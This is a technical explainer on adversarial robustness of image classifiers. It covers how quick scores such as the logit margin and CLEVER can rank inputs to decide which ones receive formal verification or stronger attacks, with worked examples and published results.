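# Using quick robustness estimates to choose which inputs get formal verification or stronger attacks

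## What is a robustness check, and why not run the best one on every input?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a number called a logit for each class, and picks the class with the largest logit. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a tiny, well-chosen change to the input can make a network pick a different class, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verification methods. A robustness check tests whether such a change exists for one input. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from image classifiers and may not carry over to other kinds of network.

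A robustness check needs a limit on how much the input can change. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it depends on a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. All inputs within ε of the original form the ε-ball around it. Under ℓ∞ this ball is a box, because each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. A typical budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

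An adversarial example is a point in the ε-ball that receives a different class from the original input. An input with such a point nearby is vulnerable, and an input without one is robust. Neither word says whether the class is correct: a network can be robustly wrong. The input margin is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision,

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : class(x + δ) ≠ class(x) },

so an input is vulnerable when its margin is below ε and robust when its margin is above it.

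### Bounds from above, bounds from below, and scores

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what each tool can establish. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units of the usual ReLU type, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Class A always has logit 1, and class B has logit h₁ + h₂. At the point (0, 0), the logit of B is 0, so the network picks A with a logit margin (the gap between the two largest logits) of 1. Inside a box of half-width ε around that point, the logit of B can rise to at most 2ε. This exceeds the logit of A once ε passes 0.5, so the input margin is 0.5.

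Now suppose we don't know that the input margin is 0.5. An attack, meaning a search for an adversarial example, might try the point (0.6, 0), where B has logit 1.2 and the model predicts B. This proves that the margin is at most 0.6, and any successful attack gives an upper bound in the same way. A weaker attack that changes only x₂ would find nothing until the change exceeded 1. With changes limited to 0.7, it would fail even though the input is vulnerable, so a failed attack gives no bound on the margin.

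A verifier instead tries to prove that no point in the box changes the decision. A crude proof here uses the fact that neither hidden unit can exceed 2ε. The logit of B therefore cannot exceed 4ε, which is below 1 when ε is below 0.25, so the input margin is at least 0.25. The better attack showed that the margin is at most 0.6, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.6.

The logit margin of 1 gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the distance. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the logit margin to 10 without changing any decision or input margin. Even without rescaling, the point (−1, 0) in the same network also has a logit margin of 1, but its input margin is 1.0, twice that of (0, 0). A robustness score of this kind can rank inputs, and for some networks it ranks them well, but it cannot replace either bound.

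### From single inputs to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and robustly. Since no practical tool settles every input, the honest form of the result is an interval:

share certified ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 1 − share misclassified − share successfully attacked.

The certified share here includes only inputs that the network classifies correctly. For example, suppose a network misclassifies 150 of 1,000 test images. A verifier certifies 550 of the remaining 850, an attack succeeds on 200, and 100 stay unresolved. Robust accuracy is then between 55% and 65%. Each further certificate raises the lower bound by 0.1 percentage points, and each further successful attack reduces the upper bound by the same amount.

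In practice, the interval that bounds a network's robust accuracy can be wide. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes this interval and gives an example on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Attacks showed that robust accuracy was at most 48%, while a computationally intensive verifier on its own certified only 22%. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest annual contest between verifiers, includes results for two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, at a perturbation budget of 2/255. On the narrower network, the verifier certified 66.04% of 10,000 test images and ran out of time on 6.58%. On the wider one, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%. Adding the timeouts to the certified shares gives intervals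 of 66.04% to 72.62% for the narrower network and 60.28% to 74.61% for the wider one. A table of certified accuracy would rank the narrower network first, but the wider one could be more robust, depending on how many of the unresolved images are robust on each network.

### How verifiers work

An incomplete verifier replaces the network with an easier-to-analyse model whose possible outputs include all of the network's. If this replacement never changes the decision inside the box, neither does the network. The looseness comes from ReLU units whose input z can be either negative or positive. A common linear relaxation lets the output of such a unit lie anywhere between max(0, z) and the straight line that joins the two ends of its range. In the toy network with ε = 0.4, z runs from −0.8 to 0.8 for both units, and the line is (z + 0.8)/2. Adding the two lines gives an upper bound of x₁ + 0.8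 on the logit of B. This bound reaches 1.2 in the box, while the logit's true maximum is 0.8. Because 1.2 exceeds the logit of A, the verifier cannot certify the input, even though it is robust. Semidefinite relaxations, which use quadratic constraints, are often tighter but take much more computation. Meng and colleagues point out that the looseness accumulates from layer to layer in deeper networks, so an incomplete verifier can finish quickly without reaching a conclusion.

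A complete verifier removes the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. Branch-and-bound does this one unit at a time. In the same example, suppose first that x₁ + x₂ is negative. Then h₁ is exactly 0, the ceiling on B drops to 0.8, and that case is closed. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the relaxed h₂ still leaves the ceiling at 1.2, so the verifier has to split on the second unit too. Both of the resulting cases give 0.8, and the input is certified. Mixed-integer programming encodes the same choice as a binary variable d for each ReLU. With M a constant larger than any value the unit's input can take in either direction, the four inequalities

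y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + M·d, y ≤ M·(1 − d)

force the output y to equal z when d = 0 and to equal 0 when d = 1, and a general-purpose solver searches over the binary variables. The developers of PyRAT, one of the tools in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe completeness as a promise to return "a true or false result given enough time".

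An exact check can be slow because n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases, and there is good reason to think that no method avoids this growth in general. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete. They use the fact that ReLU networks can compute any Boolean formula to build a network whose adversarial examples correspond to assignments that make the formula true. A fast exact attack would therefore also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem, quickly. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. Both results concern the worst case, so many inputs may still be easy.

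The two complexity classes also reflect how easily each kind of answer can be checked in practice. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network on it once. A certificate usually comes with no such simple check, so relying on it means trusting that the verifier has no bugs. The organisers of the 2026 competition checked every submitted counterexample by running the network, but they list machine-checkable proofs of robustness as a longer-term goal. In the main track, they counted at least one answer from eight of the thirteen tools as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, including one from the winner.

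### What current verifiers can settle

The competition gives a fair picture of the state of the art, though its benchmarks lean towards hard cases. Its rules cap the summed time limits of a benchmark at six hours, or less than two minutes per image for 200 images. One benchmark uses two networks of 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and allows 100 seconds per image. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It certified 127 of the 200 images and found counterexamples for 33, leaving a fifth unresolved. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images that a basic relaxation could certify, so the share resolved would be higher on an ordinary test set.

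A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool settled all 18 problems on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. On a benchmark of vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters, it certified 123 of 200 images, while a tool that finished tenth overall certified all 200.

Ladner and colleagues also include a deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, which runs an ordinary attack, then tries linear relaxation, and never splits the problem into cases. On a malware-classification benchmark it settled 149 of 150 problems, one fewer than the winner. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark it found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winner, but certified nothing. More computationally intensive methods are therefore unnecessary for some inputs but required for others.

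The experiment behind the two CIFAR-10 intervals above gives the clearest measure of how much computing time verification can take. It ran 60,000 checks across six networks, all trained to be easier to verify, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each check. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of them, about 5%, without producing a certificate or a counterexample. Those timeouts alone would take one machine nearly 35 days to run in sequence. The competition itself used 60 problems from this experiment as a separate benchmark, with the slow ones heavily over-represented, and the winner settled 38 of them.

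### The proposal

If the best check is too slow to run on every input, someone has to choose which inputs get it. Triage makes that choice using a score that is quick to compute. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) study the logit margin as a sign of vulnerability in networks trained to resist attacks. Computing the margin takes one ordinary run of the network. At the end of their discussion of related work, they suggest that, at scale, such detection could help filter the samples that go on to formal verification or a more thorough attack.

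They propose this use, but none of their experiments sends inputs to a verifier or measures the time saved. They also don't say which end of the ranking should get formal verification and which should get stronger attacks. That choice depends on what the evaluator wants.

Someone looking for failures should run the strong attack first on the inputs that the score flags as likely vulnerable. Every successful attack produces a concrete adversarial example, and a bad ranking only wastes time and leaves some failures undiscovered.

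Someone who needs certificates has reason to start with inputs that look comfortably robust, unless a fast relaxation has already certified them. Verification cannot certify a vulnerable input, although a complete verifier may still return a counterexample.

Measuring robust accuracy takes more care, because any choice guided by the score makes the sample unrepresentative. Suppose an evaluator attacks the 100 most suspicious of 1,000 correctly classified images and breaks 90. Those 90 successes lower the bracket's ceiling by nine points, however the evaluator picked the images. But the 90% success rate doesn't apply to the whole set. Extrapolating a percentage requires a random sample somewhere in the procedure. Ngnawé and colleagues test a method that uses one. They attack 500 random images out of 10,000, use the results to choose a cut-off for the logit margin, and then count the correctly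 classified images above the cut-off in the full set. This estimates what attacks would find but does not certify any image.

### Judging a ranking

Three measures recur in this literature, and four invented inputs are enough to explain them.

| Input | Input margin (in units of 1/255) | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.5 |
| b | 6 | 2.0 |
| c | 10 | 1.5 |
| d | 14 | 3.0 |

Kendall rank correlation, written τ, compares how two rankings order every pair of inputs, and it does not depend on the budget. Here the two columns agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on the order of b and c. τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

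AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on the budget. It is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen vulnerable input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen robust one, so random guessing gives 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, a and b are vulnerable and c and d are robust. The logit margin correctly orders three of the four pairs of one vulnerable and one robust input, all but b and c, so its AUROC is 0.75. With a budget of 12/255, c is also vulnerable, so the order of b and c no longer matters and the AUROC rises to 1, even though the logit margins are the same.

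The most useful figure for triage is the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. This is the share of robust inputs that a score flags when its cut-off is set to flag 95% of the vulnerable ones. At a budget of 8/255, the example needs a cut-off of 2.0 to catch both a and b. This also flags c, so the rate is 50%. If 4,000 of 10,000 images are vulnerable, a score with an FPR@95 of 20% flags 3,800 vulnerable images and 1,200 robust ones. The slower check then has to cover 5,000 images, and the other 5,000 include 200 vulnerable images that the score missed. A score with an excellent AUROC can still produce a workload of this size.

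All of these measures need a true answer to compare the score with, and nobody has one for large networks. Ngnawé and colleagues use the distance found by FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, as the input margin. As a check, they compared the share of images that were classified correctly and had a FAB distance above 8/255 with the robust accuracy reported by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 models and by 0.48 for CIFAR-100 models. They agree closely, but both come from attacks. If every attack misses the same adversarial example, the input is labeled robust in the reference data, and a score that flags it is counted as a false alarm.

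## How much does one forward pass reveal about an input's vulnerability?

A forward pass, meaning a single run of a network, yields the logit margin at almost no extra cost. If class i has the largest logit and f_k(x) stands for the logit of class k, the logit margin is

d_out(x) = f_i(x) − max_{j≠i} f_j(x).

The toy network above showed that this number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the input margin. It still ranks inputs well on some networks, but not on others.

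### From logits to distances

The last layer of a classifier is usually linear. The layers before it turn an image into a list of numbers called features, z = h(x), and the last layer computes each logit as

f_k(x) = w_k · z + b_k,

with a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class. In the space of features, the boundary between classes i and j is therefore flat, and its distance from z has an exact formula. Changing the features by η changes the gap f_i − f_j by (w_i − w_j) · η. Hölder's inequality limits this change to ‖w_i − w_j‖_q times ‖η‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the best choice of direction reaches the limit. The smallest change of features that closes the gap therefore has size

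(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖_q.

The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of these values over all classes other than i. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. Suppose class A leads B by 2 and C by 3, and the weight differences have norm 1 for B and 2 for C. The boundary with B is then 2 away and the boundary with C is only 1.5 away, although B determines the logit margin. If every pair of weight vectors is the same distance c apart, the runner-up's boundary is always the nearest. Its distance is d_out(x)/c, and dividing by c doesn't change the ranking because c is the same for every input.

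Real networks satisfy this equidistance assumption only roughly. Ngnawé and colleagues computed the score with and without dividing by the norms for 26 networks. On the 13 that classify CIFAR-100 images, dividing changed the false positive rate at 95% detection by less than one percentage point. It helped more on CIFAR-10, where 12 of 13 networks improved and one network's rate fell from 30.9% to 25.7%. They call the effect negligible and prefer the plain logit margin, because the exact version needs a minimum over all the other classes. But with ten classes, the exact version needs only nine divisions by numbers that depend only on the network, so it adds little computation where it helps.

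An attacker changes pixels rather than features, so the ranking also depends on the earlier layers. Their effect shows up in the ratio

s(x) = d_out(x) / d_in(x),

where d_in(x) is the input margin, written d(x) earlier. When the nearest boundary is the one with the runner-up class, s(x) is the average rate at which the logit gap closes on the straight path to that boundary. If s were the same for every input, the logit margin and the input margin would give identical rankings. In the toy network, s is 2 at (0, 0) but 1 at (−1, 0), because both hidden units stay at zero for the first half of the path from (−1, 0). This is how two points with the same logit margin can have different input margins.

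A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change. If L applies to the logit gap, then s is at most L, which gives the lower bound d_in(x) ≥ d_out(x)/L. The main theorem in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) rests on this ratio of logit margin to local Lipschitz constant. But an upper limit on s is not enough to rank inputs by input margin. With L = 1, one input might have an input margin of 1 and a logit margin of 0.9, while another has an input margin of 2 and a logit margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the bound, but the logit margin ranks them in the wrong order. Ngnawé and colleagues use this argument to reject the idea that smoothness explains why the score works on robust networks.

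A large logit margin also does not imply a small L. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large logit margin and a tiny loss at a point, yet an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant around it. For example, suppose the input is a single variable x and the logit gap is A − n|x|. At x = 0, the logit margin is A and the input margin is A/n, so raising n brings the boundary as close as desired without changing the logit margin.

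### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for every two inputs,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂).

They prove that the logit margin detects vulnerable inputs perfectly at every budget ε if and only if this property holds. Detection is perfect when, for each E, there is a cut-off λ such that every vulnerable input has a logit margin of at most λ and every robust input has a larger one.

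Two of the four invented inputs in the table above show that the property is necessary. Input b is closer to the boundary than c but has the larger logit margin. At any budget between their input margins, b is vulnerable and c is robust, but any logit-margin cut-off that flags b also flags c, so perfect detection is impossible.

For the other direction, take a finite set of inputs to a margin-consistent network and a budget ε. Let x₀ be the vulnerable input in the set with the largest input margin, and set λ = d_out(x₀). An input in the set is vulnerable exactly when its input margin is no larger than that of x₀, which by margin consistency is exactly when its logit margin is no larger than λ.

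The proof does not cover ties. Two inputs with equal input margins but different logit margins violate the definition, yet they cause no detection errors because at every budget they are either both vulnerable or both robust. A slightly weaker definition fixes this by requiring only that a larger input margin always come with a larger logit margin.

The theorem guarantees that a cut-off exists but gives no way to compute it from the network alone. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the cut-off that catches 95% of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images is 1.20 on one of the tested networks and 11.04 on another. Evaluators therefore have to set the cut-off for each new network by attacking a sample of images before they can use the score to separate likely vulnerable inputs from likely robust ones. They don't need a cut-off if they only want to rank inputs by score.

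Trained networks are unlikely to be perfectly margin-consistent. Kendall's τ measures how close a network comes. A network with a modest τ can still identify vulnerable inputs well at a single perturbation budget, because only the order of vulnerable inputs relative to robust ones matters there.

### Results on 32 networks

The main experiment covers 32 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Most come from RobustBench, a public collection of such models, and Ngnawé and colleagues trained a few smaller ones. For all 10,000 test images in each dataset, they compared the logit margin with the FAB distance, placing no limit on perturbation size.

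The two rankings agree well on 30 of the 32 networks. The table gives the range across those 30. It also includes smaller experiments on CIFAR-10 networks trained for the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance) and on networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Networks | Budget | Kendall τ | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
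| 13 on CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| 10 on CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 6% to 22% |
| 5 on ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 25% to 36% |

A τ of 0.75 means that the logit margin puts 87.5% of all pairs of images in the right order. That is impressive for a by-product of classification, but the margin also wrongly flags about one in eight robust images as vulnerable on the best of the 30 networks, and 18% at the median. With such error rates, the computing time saved depends on the share of vulnerable images and how long the slower check takes.

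The ImageNet correlations are less precise because they rest on only 1,000 images per network. The only vision transformer among the five ImageNet networks has the lowest correlation, with a τ of 0.63. One network is weak evidence that correlations are lower for transformers in general, and the three transformers in the CIFAR experiments have correlations between 0.71 and 0.81.

A correlation across all classes might arise only because some classes have larger margins of both kinds than others. To check this, Ngnawé and colleagues computed the correlation within each class. On a network with a strong overall correlation, it remained strong in every class, so the score also distinguishes between images of the same class. The correlation varied considerably between classes on a network where it was weak overall.

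Detection also remains good across a wide range of budgets on the two networks for which AUROC is plotted against the budget. Below 2/255 or above 16/255, one of the two groups becomes so small that the comparison is much less meaningful.

An evaluator cannot infer from a network's high robust accuracy that the logit margin will rank its inputs well. One of the two networks on which it fails has a robust accuracy of 64%, among the highest in the CIFAR-10 group. Yet a CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of only 19% has a τ of 0.83.

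### Two networks on which the score fails

Both exceptions classify CIFAR-10. One has a τ of 0.28, an AUROC of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 83% at 95% detection. The other has a τ of 0.43, an AUROC of 0.83 and almost the same false positive rate. Nothing in the forward pass indicates either failure.

Ngnawé and colleagues don't explain the failures, but both failing networks were trained with methods that estimate each image's distance to the boundary and try to increase it. Standard adversarial training instead attacks every training image within the same fixed budget and updates the network to classify the perturbed image correctly.

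The network with a τ of 0.28 comes from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), where MMA stands for max-margin adversarial. For a correctly classified image, the algorithm runs PGD, an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and pulls the result back inside the allowed ball. It then searches along the direction PGD found until it reaches the decision boundary. Training lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away from the image. The algorithm skips this step for images whose margin already exceeds a ceiling, set to 32/255 for this network. It also gives one third of the weight to the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image.

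The other failing network uses DyART, which Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) designed in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* to give priority to the smallest input margins. DyART adds a penalty to the ordinary loss that falls exponentially as the input margin grows and, in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, is zero beyond 16/255. They used input margins partly because a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger input margin, which turned out to be true of their own network.

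Differences in the ratio s(x) may explain this. Standard adversarial training lowers the loss at the same distance from every image, which may keep s similar across images. A method that works at each image's own boundary uses a distance that varies between images, while the ordinary loss still favors a large logit margin on the unperturbed image, even when the boundary is close. If training produces similar logit margins for an image near its boundary and one far from its boundary, s must be larger for the nearer one, and the ranking gets worse.

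Comparisons with other networks rule out two simpler explanations. The ordinary loss alone cannot be responsible. TRADES, a widely used method, combines that loss with a robustness penalty at a fixed budget, and the two TRADES networks in the set have correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. Xu and colleagues also trained their network on generated images, for which they credit Wang and colleagues. But a network by Wang and colleagues with the same architecture has a correlation of 0.74, so the generated images alone don't explain the result either.

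One ℓ2 network in the table counts against blaming the training method itself. It was trained with the MMA method and has the same architecture as the failing network. Its τ of 0.66 and false positive rate of 22% are the worst of the ten ℓ2 networks, but they are nowhere near a failure. Optimising input margins directly may therefore weaken the ranking without always destroying it. This remains a hypothesis because it rests on two failures and one partial exception. Training the same architecture with and without the margin objective, under the same norm, would test it.

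The measured distances might also be part of the problem. Ding and colleagues reported that their MMA network was robust on 47.2% of test images at 8/255, using a large set of PGD attacks. The stronger AutoAttack reduces this to 41.4%. For a TRADES network that they evaluated in the same way, the corresponding figures are 52.9% and 53.1%. PGD evidently missed adversarial examples on the MMA network that other attacks could find. Ding and colleagues had noticed that an early version of their training made the loss very flat around each image, which made PGD less effective, and they added the ordinary loss to counteract this. If FAB also overestimates some distances on this network, the true correlation could differ from 0.28.

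### Learning a score from the features

For the two failing networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict the input margin from the features. They call its output a pseudo-margin. To get measured distances for training, they first ran an attack on 5,000 randomly chosen training images. They fitted the small network to 4,000 of these by minimising the squared error of its predictions, and held back 1,000 for validation.

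On the test images, the new score was a clear improvement:

| Network | Score | Kendall τ | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| MMA | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| DyART | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| DyART | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The pseudo-margin only partly fixes the problem. Both networks still have a higher false positive rate with it than any of the other 30 has with the plain logit margin. On the MMA network, the score still flags half of the robust images.

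Still, the small network takes only the features as input, so its improvement means they must contain more information about the input margin than the logit margin does. Unequal weight norms explain little of the difference, since using the exact distance to the boundary in feature space raises τ on the MMA network only from 0.28 to 0.32. More likely, the same distance in feature space corresponds to different pixel distances for different images, and the small network learns to correct for this.

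Unlike the logit margin, the pseudo-margin requires attacking thousands of images on each network before it can be used, which is worthwhile only if many more inputs will be assessed later. Also, if FAB overestimates the distance for a recognisable kind of image, the small network can learn the same overestimate, and its predictions will then agree with FAB's distances on the test set. A higher τ is therefore no evidence that the distances are correct.

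### Why the ranking might survive the network

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one behave locally like an isometry, a map that preserves distances. They allow for a scaling factor κ and require this only in directions perpendicular to the decision boundary:

‖x − x′‖ = κ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

Let x′ be the boundary point nearest to the image x. If the map preserves distances in this way, the features of x′ are the boundary point nearest to the features of x in feature space, and the input margin is κ times the distance between them. Under the equidistance assumption, that distance is proportional to the logit margin, so ranking inputs by either margin gives the same order.

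The restriction to certain directions matters because a network can't preserve distances in every direction when it reduces an image to fewer dimensions. A ResNet-18, one of the architectures in the experiment, reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image to 512 features. Having the same κ for all images also matters, because a network that preserved distances around each image could still give a poor ranking if the scale changed from one image to the next.

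The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Across images, the distance in feature space between an image and the adversarial example that FAB found for it correlates with both the input margin and the logit margin. A distance-preserving map would produce both correlations, but so would a looser relationship in which larger pixel distances merely tend to give larger feature distances. The experiment also does not check whether the nearest boundary point in pixel space maps to the nearest one in feature space, and the argument depends on that step.

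Ngnawé and colleagues also warn about neural collapse, a state that networks can approach when training continues long after they have learned to classify every training image correctly. The features of all images in a class converge towards the class average, and the weight vectors become equally distant from one another. Complete collapse would make the equidistance assumption exactly true, but it would also make the logit margin useless, because all images in a class would have the same features and therefore the same score. In practice, collapse is never complete, and they argue that the small remaining deviations from the class average carry the information about distance.

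Some evidence suggests that collapse is less of a threat to the ranking than it sounds. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports severe collapse after standard adversarial training, on both clean and perturbed images, but none after TRADES. If such collapse ruined the ranking, TRADES networks should have a clear advantage. Yet the ResNet-18s that Ngnawé and colleagues list for the two methods have nearly the same τ, 0.75 for standard adversarial training and 0.74 for TRADES, and the TRADES network has the higher false positive rate. This comparison is loose, because Ngnawé and colleagues did not measure collapse in either network and may have stopped training before it became severe.

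### Undefended networks

All these results concern networks trained to resist attacks. An ordinary network has few robust inputs for the score to distinguish from vulnerable ones. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a partly trained CIFAR-10 network with no defence classified 85% of images correctly but had 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Most of the images they measured on this network had input margins below 4/255. When every correctly classified image is vulnerable, an evaluator can skip the ranking and report that the network is not robust.

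The order of the images could still matter at a much smaller budget. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) studied a related score, confidence, on ordinary CIFAR networks. Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. They measured the smallest perturbation with which a simple one-step attack changed the network's decision on each image. They then tested whether confidence could identify the images that needed an unusually small or large perturbation, and compared it with a detector trained on the features of three other networks.

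Raina and Gales measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged images that belong to the target group with the share of the group that the method finds. For the hardest images to attack on CIFAR-100, the target network's own confidence scored 0.13, against 0.39 for the trained detector. On CIFAR-10, confidence did better, scoring 0.50 against 0.44. For the easiest images to attack, the two methods were close on both datasets. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the boundary. Their CIFAR-100 results support this for the images hardest to attack, but their CIFAR-10 results are less clear. They did not test the logit margin itself.

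### Later tests

No one appears to have independently repeated the main experiment by using attacks to measure distances on a new set of robust networks. Later work has applied the idea or studied related questions.

In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied margin consistency to microscope images of lung tumours. They used 203,226 patches from 143 slides and trained networks to distinguish five tumour subtypes. They report Kendall correlations between the logit margin and distance in feature space of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, and treat these as confirmation of margin consistency. But both quantities come from the same logits, and with equal weight norms they would correlate perfectly on any network, robust or not. The correlations are therefore little evidence of how far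 a slide is from the decision boundary in pixels, which is what an attack would exploit.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) provides more relevant evidence from 84 training runs, 48 of convolutional networks and 36 of transformers. It tests whether measuring how a network's outputs move under perturbation helps identify wrong classifications once the margin between its top classes is known. On clean data, adding the perturbation measures improved the AUROC by only 0.003 on average. In the convolutional networks, the average movement of the logits was almost unrelated to the margin, with a rank correlation of −0.02, so the images whose class flipped were mostly those with small margins. This is what one would expect if s(x) varied little with the margin. However, the movement is an average over perturbations, whereas an attack searches for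 the most damaging one, so an image can withstand typical perturbations and still have an adversarial example nearby.

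## What other quick scores exist, and where does each fail?

The logit margin does not account for how fast the logits change as the pixels change. Some scores estimate that rate from gradients. Others count how often random changes alter the decision, and still others use a small network trained on the results of attacks. These scores require anywhere from one extra pass through a network to many millions, and none of them proves that an input is robust.

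### Dividing the margin by the gradient

Write g_j(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) for the logit gap between the chosen class i and another class j. If this gap were a linear function of the pixels, the distance to the nearest boundary would be

r(x) = min_{j≠i} g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖_q,

with 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before. This is the formula for feature space again, with the gradient with respect to the pixels in place of the difference between two weight vectors. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, takes a step of this size towards the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the class changes. A score needs only the first estimate. That takes one forward pass and one backward pass (a gradient computation) for each competing class, or a single backward pass if the evaluator considers only the runner-up.

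Suppose the logit gap between two classes is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2. At (0, 0) the gap is 2 and its gradient is (3, 4), so the straight-line (ℓ₂) distance to the boundary is 2/√(3² + 4²) = 0.4. The ℓ∞ distance is 2/(3 + 4), or about 0.29, and lowering both inputs by 2/7 brings the gap to zero. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the gap and the gradient by ten, so these distances stay the same, while the plain logit margin becomes ten times larger.

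Curvature can push the estimate in either direction. Take two inputs, u and v, each with a single variable x that starts at 0:

gap of u: 1 − x − 2x²

gap of v: 1 − x + (2/9)x²

At the start, u and v both have a gap of 1 and a slope of −1, so both score 1. But the gap of u reaches zero at x = 0.5 and the gap of v at x = 1.5. The score ranks them as equal, even though it is twice the true distance for u and two thirds of it for v.

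A ReLU network has no curvature while the same units stay active, but its gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. In the toy network from the first section, both hidden units are off at (−1, 0). The gradient there is zero, so the estimated distance is infinite, although the input margin is 1.0.

### CLEVER: sampling the gradient nearby

A safe estimate needs the largest gradient anywhere near the input. Let L_j be the largest value of ‖∇g_j‖_q within a ball of radius R around x. This is a Lipschitz constant for the gap within the ball, so, as before, no change smaller than

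min( g_j(x) / L_j, R )

can make class j overtake class i. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that this lower bound also holds for ReLU networks. Computing L_j exactly is impractical on a large network, so their score, CLEVER, estimates it from samples.

CLEVER draws 1,024 random points in the ball, computes the gradient norm at each, and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and uses the fitted distribution's upper limit in place of L_j. The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the rescaled maxima of many independent draws settle into a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit.

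In a standard statistical test, the fit was acceptable for more than 93% of images on every network. But the test compares the curve only with the sampled gradients. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each region where the same units are active, and the samples can all miss a small region with a steep gradient.

CLEVER is quick only in comparison with exact verification. The full setting needs 512,000 gradients for each image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually suffice, but one batch took 5 seconds for a ResNet-50 on a graphics card of the time, so 50 batches would take about four minutes per image and target class. Scoring an image against all classes repeats this for every class, so the notes to the CLEVER code suggest using the runner-up class as a rough substitute.

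On ImageNet, the average CLEVER score for a ResNet-50 with random target classes was 0.30 in the ℓ2 norm. The CW attack, one of the strongest at the time, needed an average change of 0.65 to succeed. But for some images, the score exceeded the distance at which the attack had succeeded, so it was certainly too high. This happened for up to 4% of images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the target class. It never happened under ℓ∞, but the scores there were far below the attack distances (0.002 against 0.025 for ResNet-50).

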